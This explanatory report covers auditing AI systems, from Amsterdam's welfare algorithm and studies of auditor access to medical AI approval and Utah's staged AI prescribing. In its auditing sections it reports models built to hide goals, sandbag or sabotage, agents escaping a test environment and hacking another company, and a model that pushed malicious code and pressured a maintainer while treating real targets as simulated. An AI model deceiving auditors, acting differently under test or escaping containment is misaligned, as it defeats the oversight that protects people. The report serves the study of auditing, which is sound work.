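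In November 2023, the alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed in April 2024. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the personal data commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty. She thinks the city needed to decide how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it.

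Existing law gives little help with that decision. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, argue that the general principles of Dutch administrative law, such as taking due care, are too abstract to settle such questions. They propose building a body of reasoned public judgements on individual cases. The EU's AI Act, which treats many systems for public benefits as high-risk, doesn't set a limit on bias either. If Amsterdam had chosen a maximum gap and a sample size before the pilot, it would have known what result would justify continuing.

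### Whether the city was right to stop

The assessment did keep a doubtful system out of permanent use. If the city had relied on its tests on past applications, it would have launched a model that seemed fairer and more accurate than its staff. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is small compared with the harm in the childcare scandal. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue testing for about another year. A larger sample might have shown whether the new bias was real, but more applicants would have faced needless investigations.

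The Participation Council and de Zwart think the city should never have got as far as a pilot. De Zwart doubts that judging people by the past behaviour of others is legitimate, and asks why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Better test results would not answer this objection. City councillors could have debated it at the start, but they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit takes a middle position, that governments may profile welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without using protected characteristics such as gender.

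Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that cancelling it also meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased. This is a strong argument for testing caseworkers too, but it does little to justify keeping the model, since the pilot did not clearly show that the model was fairer. The city already has a method for testing caseworkers, having measured their false positives in 2022. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

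The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. In *(On)benutte ruimte in de bijstand* (2026), the Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the Dutch labour inspectorate, interviewed 18 caseworkers in nine municipalities and discussed fictional applications with them. The caseworkers differed in how far they took applicants' circumstances into account, even within the same municipality, and the inspectorate warned that this could lead to unequal treatment. It did not measure error rates by sex or nationality. When members of parliament asked about the findings, the minister replied in *Antwoord van minister Aartsen (Werk en Participatie)* (2026) that municipal councils were responsible for supervising their own municipalities.

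## How much access an auditor needs: an experiment with a hidden goal

Auditors of commercial AI rarely get as much access as Amsterdam gave the journalists who investigated Smart Check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that competition is making companies more secretive about their models and data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access beyond querying a model is highly limited and depends on what the developer chooses to allow. To find out how much these limits matter, researchers have planted faults in models and asked auditors to find them.

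### Four teams and a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The goal was a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was.

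Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast it with a team that had the model's parameters and training data and succeeded.

Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to uncover a hidden goal using queries alone. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned not to disclose its goal when answering questions may still reveal it when writing as the user.

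The result suggests that access matters, but it comes from one model and four teams, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access. The same people could not repeat the experiment because they now knew the hidden goal.

### Automated auditors and larger sets of models

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer from earlier attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had AI agents look for the same hidden goal. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its internal activity. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching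 its training data were key to finding the goal, and an auditor with only query access would have had neither. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on this same model, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in language models, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. Their automated auditor, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any was right.

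| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue a raw text, with a helper model to write varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same kind of help | No | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

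The best tools needed only queries, which seems to contradict the experiment with the four teams. But these tools give the auditor more control than an ordinary chat window, so an auditor negotiating for "query access" should ask exactly what it includes. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them well.

The success rate also depended on how the developers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

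These success rates are also based on lenient scoring, since an auditor can succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did include sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. One team prepared five models, two of which *sandbagged*, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. Another team of three or four people had to identify those two.

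In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, even though they could inspect the models' internal activations. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, which helped them find the sandbagger they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

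Auditors do much better when nobody has tried to conceal the fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic with two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

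The automated agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they meant to do harm, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

### What each kind of access adds

Auditors often distinguish black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (everything inside the model). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system. The table applies these levels to the CV tool.

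| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The tool's output for any CV the auditor submits | Error rates, impact ratios, and whether rewording a CV changes the result |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model considered each possible answer | Signs of weakness that the final answer hides, such as an applicant who advanced by a hair |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model while it processes a CV | Clues to whether the model has registered an applicant's sex or ethnicity |
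| Parameters | The trained model itself, which the auditor can analyse and retrain | CVs calculated to make the tool fail, and abilities that earlier training suppressed |
| Training data | The CVs and past decisions that the model learned from | The source of a bias, and whether test CVs were also in the training data |
| Documents, code and staff | Design records, internal test results and the engineers' help | Known faults, shortcuts in development, and less time spent rebuilding the firm's own tests |

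The first four rows are in order of increasing access, since an auditor who has the parameters can also obtain everything above them. The last two rows are separate from this order. Amsterdam's journalists had documents and code, while an outsider who downloads an openly published model may have its parameters but know nothing about its training data.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much some of these levels of access help an auditor. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the audited model's internals it could access.

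One task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The gap can range from 0 to 1. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 typically reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them. A New York auditor who wants to estimate an impact ratio more accurately would gain more from complete data on applicants' ethnicity than from the tool's parameters.

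In another task, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response or a false one. Goyal and colleagues scored this by the chance that the auditor would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing. An auditor that saw only the model's yes or no stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

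The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals, the auditor scored 0.90. Adding access to one internal layer raised the score to 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and to 0.98 with all 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing for most of the models. A developer who refuses to share a whole model might agree to share one layer, which would usually be enough for this task.

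The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial hiring tool. But it is fairly clear that how much access an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer.

### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model might receive, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and will miss faults that appear only in circumstances nobody thought of. Clever queries can narrow the search considerably. AuditBench includes a model that praises the work of Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, which the automated auditor rarely discovered in ordinary chat. When the auditor could make the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then succeeded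 in 14 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

Their next premise is that query results can mislead even about the inputs the auditor tries. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. The auditor also can't separate the model from any filter on its outputs. If a filter blocks the CV tool's worst decisions, the tool will look sound until someone changes the filter. The task with false responses supports this premise, because the auditor who saw only final answers could not detect the deception.

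Casper and colleagues argue that the stronger methods of finding faults need access to the model's internals. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output, and use this to construct an input that makes the model fail. Retraining the model on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that its developer thought it had removed. In the sandbagging game, retraining was the auditors' most effective method, although it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made them appear to be.

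This premise is weaker for language models than for image software. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive, but note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models by testing them on open models first. Two years later, AuditBench found that querying was more useful than examining internals for most of its models. Casper and colleagues could reply that an auditor should be able to do both, since the two methods reveal different faults.

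Finally, some faults come from outside the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and illegal material that others had overlooked. For the CV tool, an auditor might learn from documents that the firm treated past recruiters' decisions as the right answers, which would explain a bias that queries could only detect.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* instead emphasizes query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system actually behaves, work on any kind of model and expose fewer of the firm's secrets. The two positions are compatible. An auditor can use queries and good data to find out how often the CV tool rejects qualified women, but needs more access to rule out a deliberately hidden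 rule, and the sandbagging game suggests that even full access may not be enough for that.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies worry that auditors will leak their trade secrets, and a stolen model could also help criminals. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The final Act partly accommodates these worries by letting a notified body examine a model's parameters only as a last resort.

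Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's analyses there, perhaps after the auditor has tested them on a mock version. It can invite auditors to a secure room at its offices, much as nuclear sites admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 of them. Contracts and laws can also punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

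None of these is completely secure. Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, so somebody has to decide which requests are safe. But refusing deeper access doesn't keep a company's secrets safe either. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

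Auditors can work on site and still have poor access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Letting them query the model in a secure room would have protected OpenAI's secrets just as well.

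Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. A nuclear regulator can afford resident experts, but a start-up with one CV tool may not have an engineer to spare for a week. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the two sides could bargain, with the company giving the auditor more data or computing power, for instance, instead of access. This should work for fairness gaps but not for false responses, where no number of yes-or-no answers helped.

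### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such tests, it is below 1%. The same formula, with the death rate of human drivers as *p*, gives the 275 million miles that an automated car would have to drive without a death.

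To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 cases, an auditor needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the total rises to about 474,000. An auditor who stops at 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases. A tool that handles five million CVs a year would make that mistake about fifty times a year.

Whether 300,000 tests are practical depends on how the auditor recognises a failure. At one query per second, a computer can submit them in three and a half days. If a person needs five minutes to judge each answer, checking them all takes 25,000 hours, or about fourteen years of full-time work.

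The problem is worse for small groups. Suppose an auditor tests the CV tool on 10,000 random applications and finds no serious errors, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall error rate. If 1% of the applicants are deaf, only 100 of the tests concern them, and the upper bound for this group is 3%. The tool could therefore fail deaf applicants a hundred times as often as the overall bound suggests. To get the same bound for deaf applicants, the auditor would need to test 10,000 applications from deaf people, or about a million random ones.

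The formula also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from real use. A thousand slightly reworded copies of one CV are not a thousand independent tests, just as the National Physical Laboratory learned less from repeated passes by the same faces than from passes by new ones. If all the test CVs are in English and a tenth of real applicants write in Polish, the auditor learns nothing about that tenth. The tool could fail on every Polish application, an overall failure rate of 10%, and still pass any number of tests.

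Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without additional assumptions. One such assumption is that the queries are a random sample of real use. If so, the results give a valid upper limit on how often the system fails. This assumption is hard to defend when testing for a hidden goal, because whatever triggers the goal may never appear in the sample.

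### Models that recognise a test

A company being audited can present a system differently to auditors than to users, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Recent language models may also change their own behaviour during a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could distinguish tests from real use.

This recognition is not always reliable. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when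 asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness is the reason, the models might behave worse in real use than in the tests, and the 3/*n* bound would not apply.

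An auditor can still learn from such a model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since a model that attacks people it wrongly believes are simulated is dangerous to real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight, and AISI lists models' growing awareness of tests among its reasons for interpreting its own results cautiously.

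### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* tools are meant to translate a model's internal activity, or activations, into ideas that people understand. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is a lie. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. Such tools could reveal things that a model's answers leave out, including signs that a system behaves well only during tests.

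Tools that examine a model's internals have had some success. One AuditBench model was biased against the regulation of AI. Using ordinary chat, the automated auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder then revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and with questions guided by these features, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. Two of the methods that needed only queries each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

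Interpretability can also give evidence that queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any list of harmless answers. An auditor could check the CV tool's activations for applicants' sex in the same way. But finding it there would prove little, since the model might infer an applicant's sex from a name without using it in the score.

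To show that an internal feature affects a model's behaviour, an auditor has to change the feature and see what happens. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three odd goals in each of two models, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. They found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued its planted goal as when it didn't. Suppressing these features strongly enough reduced the share of responses that showed the goal from 100% to zero, which is good evidence that the features drove the behaviour. However, the researchers already knew the goals and had examples of them to work from, and a real auditor would have neither advantage.

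The tools can also mislead auditors. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, so its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, tools that used the models' internals lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one model that was sandbagging but also flagged some that weren't.

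Probes may fail on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, two of the probes did no better than guessing, and more training data sometimes made the results worse. If such a probe detects no lies, the auditor can conclude only that the model hasn't told the kind of lie the probe was trained on.

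Accurate evidence doesn't help an auditor who doesn't understand it. One AuditBench model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, a good clue, but the automated auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have followed up on the clue, so this weakness may shrink as AI agents improve.

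A model's own account of its reasons is easier to read but less trustworthy. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' justifications tend not to match how they reached their decisions. Auditors also read the working notes that some models write before they answer. These notes may become less useful, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

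Discrimination is the fault that matters most for the CV tool, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) addresses it more closely than most of this research. It describes medical language models with planted biases and an automated auditor that had to find them. The auditor found racial bias most often, then gender bias, and age bias least often. When it could only query the models, it did much better on those that tended to put their bias into words, which a hiring tool that outputs only a score cannot do.

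Newer tools sometimes have excellent results on planted faults. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers used a limited form of retraining to expose hidden behaviours in all seven of the AuditBench models they tried. They had first screened thirteen models and dropped six that didn't show the planted behaviour clearly enough. The result is encouraging, but a method that works only 65% of the time would still succeed on all seven models about one time in twenty.

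Nearly all of these experiments use faults that researchers planted through narrow extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such faults may be easier to find than those that develop gradually during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. An auditor who finds something suspicious inside the CV tool should therefore use that finding to design a test with real applications. If the auditor finds nothing, the firm shouldn't present that as proof the tool is fair.

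## Medical AI and the approval of products that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised medical devices that use AI since 1995. They include programs that look for tumours in scans and monitors that detect irregular heartbeats. Makers and regulators keep records of faults in these devices, so researchers can compare the evidence for a device at its launch with what happened afterwards. Regulators have also had to decide what to do when a maker retrains approved software.

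### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the EU sorts them into four. The table leaves out the lowest US class, whose devices mostly need no review.

| Route | Devices | Who decides | Usual clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | FDA | Often none from new patients |
| US De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | FDA | Usually some clinical data |
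| US premarket approval | Highest risk | FDA | Usually clinical trials |
| EU class I | Lowest risk | The maker | The maker's own clinical evaluation |
| EU classes IIa and IIb | Medium risk | Notified body | A clinical evaluation, which may draw on published studies or a similar device |
| EU class III | Highest risk | Notified body | Normally a clinical trial |

Nearly all AI medical devices in the US reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Suppose the FDA clears program B because it resembles program A, and later clears program C because it resembles B. C may work quite differently from A, and if nobody tested A on patients, the FDA may have cleared all three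 without a clinical trial.

A maker whose device has no predicate can use the De Novo route. In 2018, the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. In the maker's test on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, IDx-DR detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of people without the disease. A De Novo decision also sets conditions for later devices of the same type, and these can include clinical testing. So some 510(k) devices need evidence from patients, although the 510(k) route itself doesn't require it.

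In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so a notified body has to assess the maker. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reviews technical files for only a sample of the maker's devices. The EU tightened these rules after a scandal over faulty breast implants, and every maker now has to keep collecting clinical evidence after launch. The EU has no public list of AI devices comparable to the FDA's, so most of the research on the evidence for these devices is American.

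### How much evidence authorised devices have

By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 903 AI devices. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 505 of them (56%) had a reported clinical performance study. Only 12 of these studies were randomised. Many of the others tested the software on stored scans or records, which can show how often it is right but not whether using it helps patients.

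Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared the recall records of the same devices. (A recall can mean a software correction, so it does not always take the product off the market.)

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

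Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. This comparison is misleading if the groups also differ in other ways. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, perhaps because hardware can also break.

Ren and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that accounted for such differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The gap is much smaller than in the raw figures, and the margins of error are wide enough that there may be no gap. For devices with missing information, the estimated recall risk was 39% higher than for devices with a study, but the data are compatible with anything from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

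The model may also have overcorrected, because it adjusted for problems reported after launch, such as wrong results. If a lack of testing lets through software that gives wrong results, and those results lead to a recall, adjusting for them hides part of the harm from not testing.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. That alone doesn't show that trials prevent recalls, because most devices that were never recalled had no trial either. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that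 it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Clinical studies probably catch some faults, but recalls are a poor way to measure how many. A device that few hospitals use will produce few complaints even if it is bad. Testing the software alone can miss what goes wrong in a clinic. In Ren and colleagues' data, the most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that people had not used them as the maker expected.

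### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, which makes the patient-record software used in many US hospitals, offered them a model that regularly recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it had not gone through any of the FDA's routes.

Epic had reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

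At the alert threshold studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The alerts would have identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the threshold to their own patients. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts, but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

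In 2022, Epic overhauled the model. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found that the original model had an AUC of 0.87 over whole hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected serious infection, because the model had largely been detecting that doctors were already worried.

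Local training may well make the model more accurate, but it also gives each hospital its own version. A good result in Michigan would be weak evidence of how well the version in Texas works.

### A trial that followed the patients

Even a good external test of the sepsis model would have shown only that its predictions were accurate, not that using it reduced deaths. A trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening came closer to measuring what matters to patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

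The researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The share for the AI group is 338 divided by 420, the total of both kinds of cancer. This share can be misleading, because it also rises if the AI finds slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers are better evidence, since they include many of the fast-growing tumours that screening is supposed to catch early. They were 12% less common with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more.

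The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on interval cancers, as the researchers had set out to show, but it did not prove that AI reduces them. AI-supported screening also produced no more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. A health service with too few radiologists could reasonably adopt it on this evidence.

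Still, the trial covered one AI product in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists, and was not designed to count deaths. The women attended screening in 2021 and 2022, but the full results did not appear until January 2026. A maker that updates its software every few months would have replaced the tested version many times by then.

### Approving changes in advance

US makers normally have to apply to the FDA again before significantly changing a device. Since December 2022, the law has also let them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises both, they can make the planned changes without applying again. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers can do this under all three US routes. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control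 Plan* (2025), which updates a December 2024 version.

Suppose a company sells software that detects 90% of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, and is to be retrained each year on new images. The company's plan for these updates would have the three parts listed in Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned changes, the method for making them and an assessment of their impact.

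1. **The changes.** The company will retrain the software to reduce false alarms, and extend it to X-ray machines from one more manufacturer. "Improving the software over time" would be too vague.
2. **The method.** The company describes where the new images will come from and how it will keep training and test images apart. It will release a new version only if the software still detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs, and if detection does not fall by more than two percentage points for either sex or any age group. It also explains how it will inform hospitals and how they can return to the old version.
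3. **The impact.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together. For example, software that gives fewer false alarms may also miss more small collapses.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the original software. A year later, the company retrains the software and halves the false alarms, while detection stays the same in every group. It can release this version, keep the test results on file and update the instructions. The next version detects more collapsed lungs overall, but its detection rate in patients over 80 falls by four percentage points, so the company can't release it under the plan. If the company also wants the software to detect pneumonia, it needs a new application, because that is a new intended use.

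Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems. These matter because the FDA does not check each new version before its release, so protection depends on the quality of the company's tests.

Small patient groups and repeated attempts are easily overlooked weaknesses. If the test images include only 100 patients over 80 with a collapsed lung, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the company could not reliably tell whether the rate had fallen by two points. As in deVadoss's simulations, repeated attempts also make it easier for a weak version to pass. If twenty slightly weak versions each have a 5% chance of passing on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A good plan would therefore set a minimum number of patients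 in each group and limit the number of attempts.

EU device law has no equivalent plan. A maker generally has to tell its notified body about a significant change and wait for approval. The device's certificate lasts at most five years, though the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to replace this limit with periodic reviews. The AI Act is more flexible because changes that the provider planned in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The company with the X-ray software could therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need its notified body's approval under device law.

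The European approach requires an outside review that can stop a bad update from reaching patients, but it can also delay a good one. If the software misses collapsed lungs in older patients and the company has a tested correction, the software will keep missing them until the correction is approved. The American plan works best for small, repeated changes whose effects a company can measure reliably before release.

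### Release in stages

Regulators can also let a product reach patients gradually and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that writes prescriptions. A state office can suspend particular state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, in what it calls a regulatory sandbox. In October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in which AI diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. The company says this is the first time a US state regulator has authorised a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions.

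A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The AI can prescribe only certain creams and gels. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe how supervision changes:

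| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None stated | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect |

To move on, Nolla needs the state's written approval and at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians. No patient may have suffered serious harm, and the AI must not have missed any case it was supposed to refuse. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

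This arrangement limits the damage from an early mistake, much as the EU's cap on registrations does for self-driving cars. It also tests the AI on its actual users, which stored photographs cannot do. But if none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm whoever prescribes them, but it would not be for heart drugs.

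Sampling is also slow to find rare mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month in the last stage, and two of them are dangerously wrong. A random 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The office therefore depends on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

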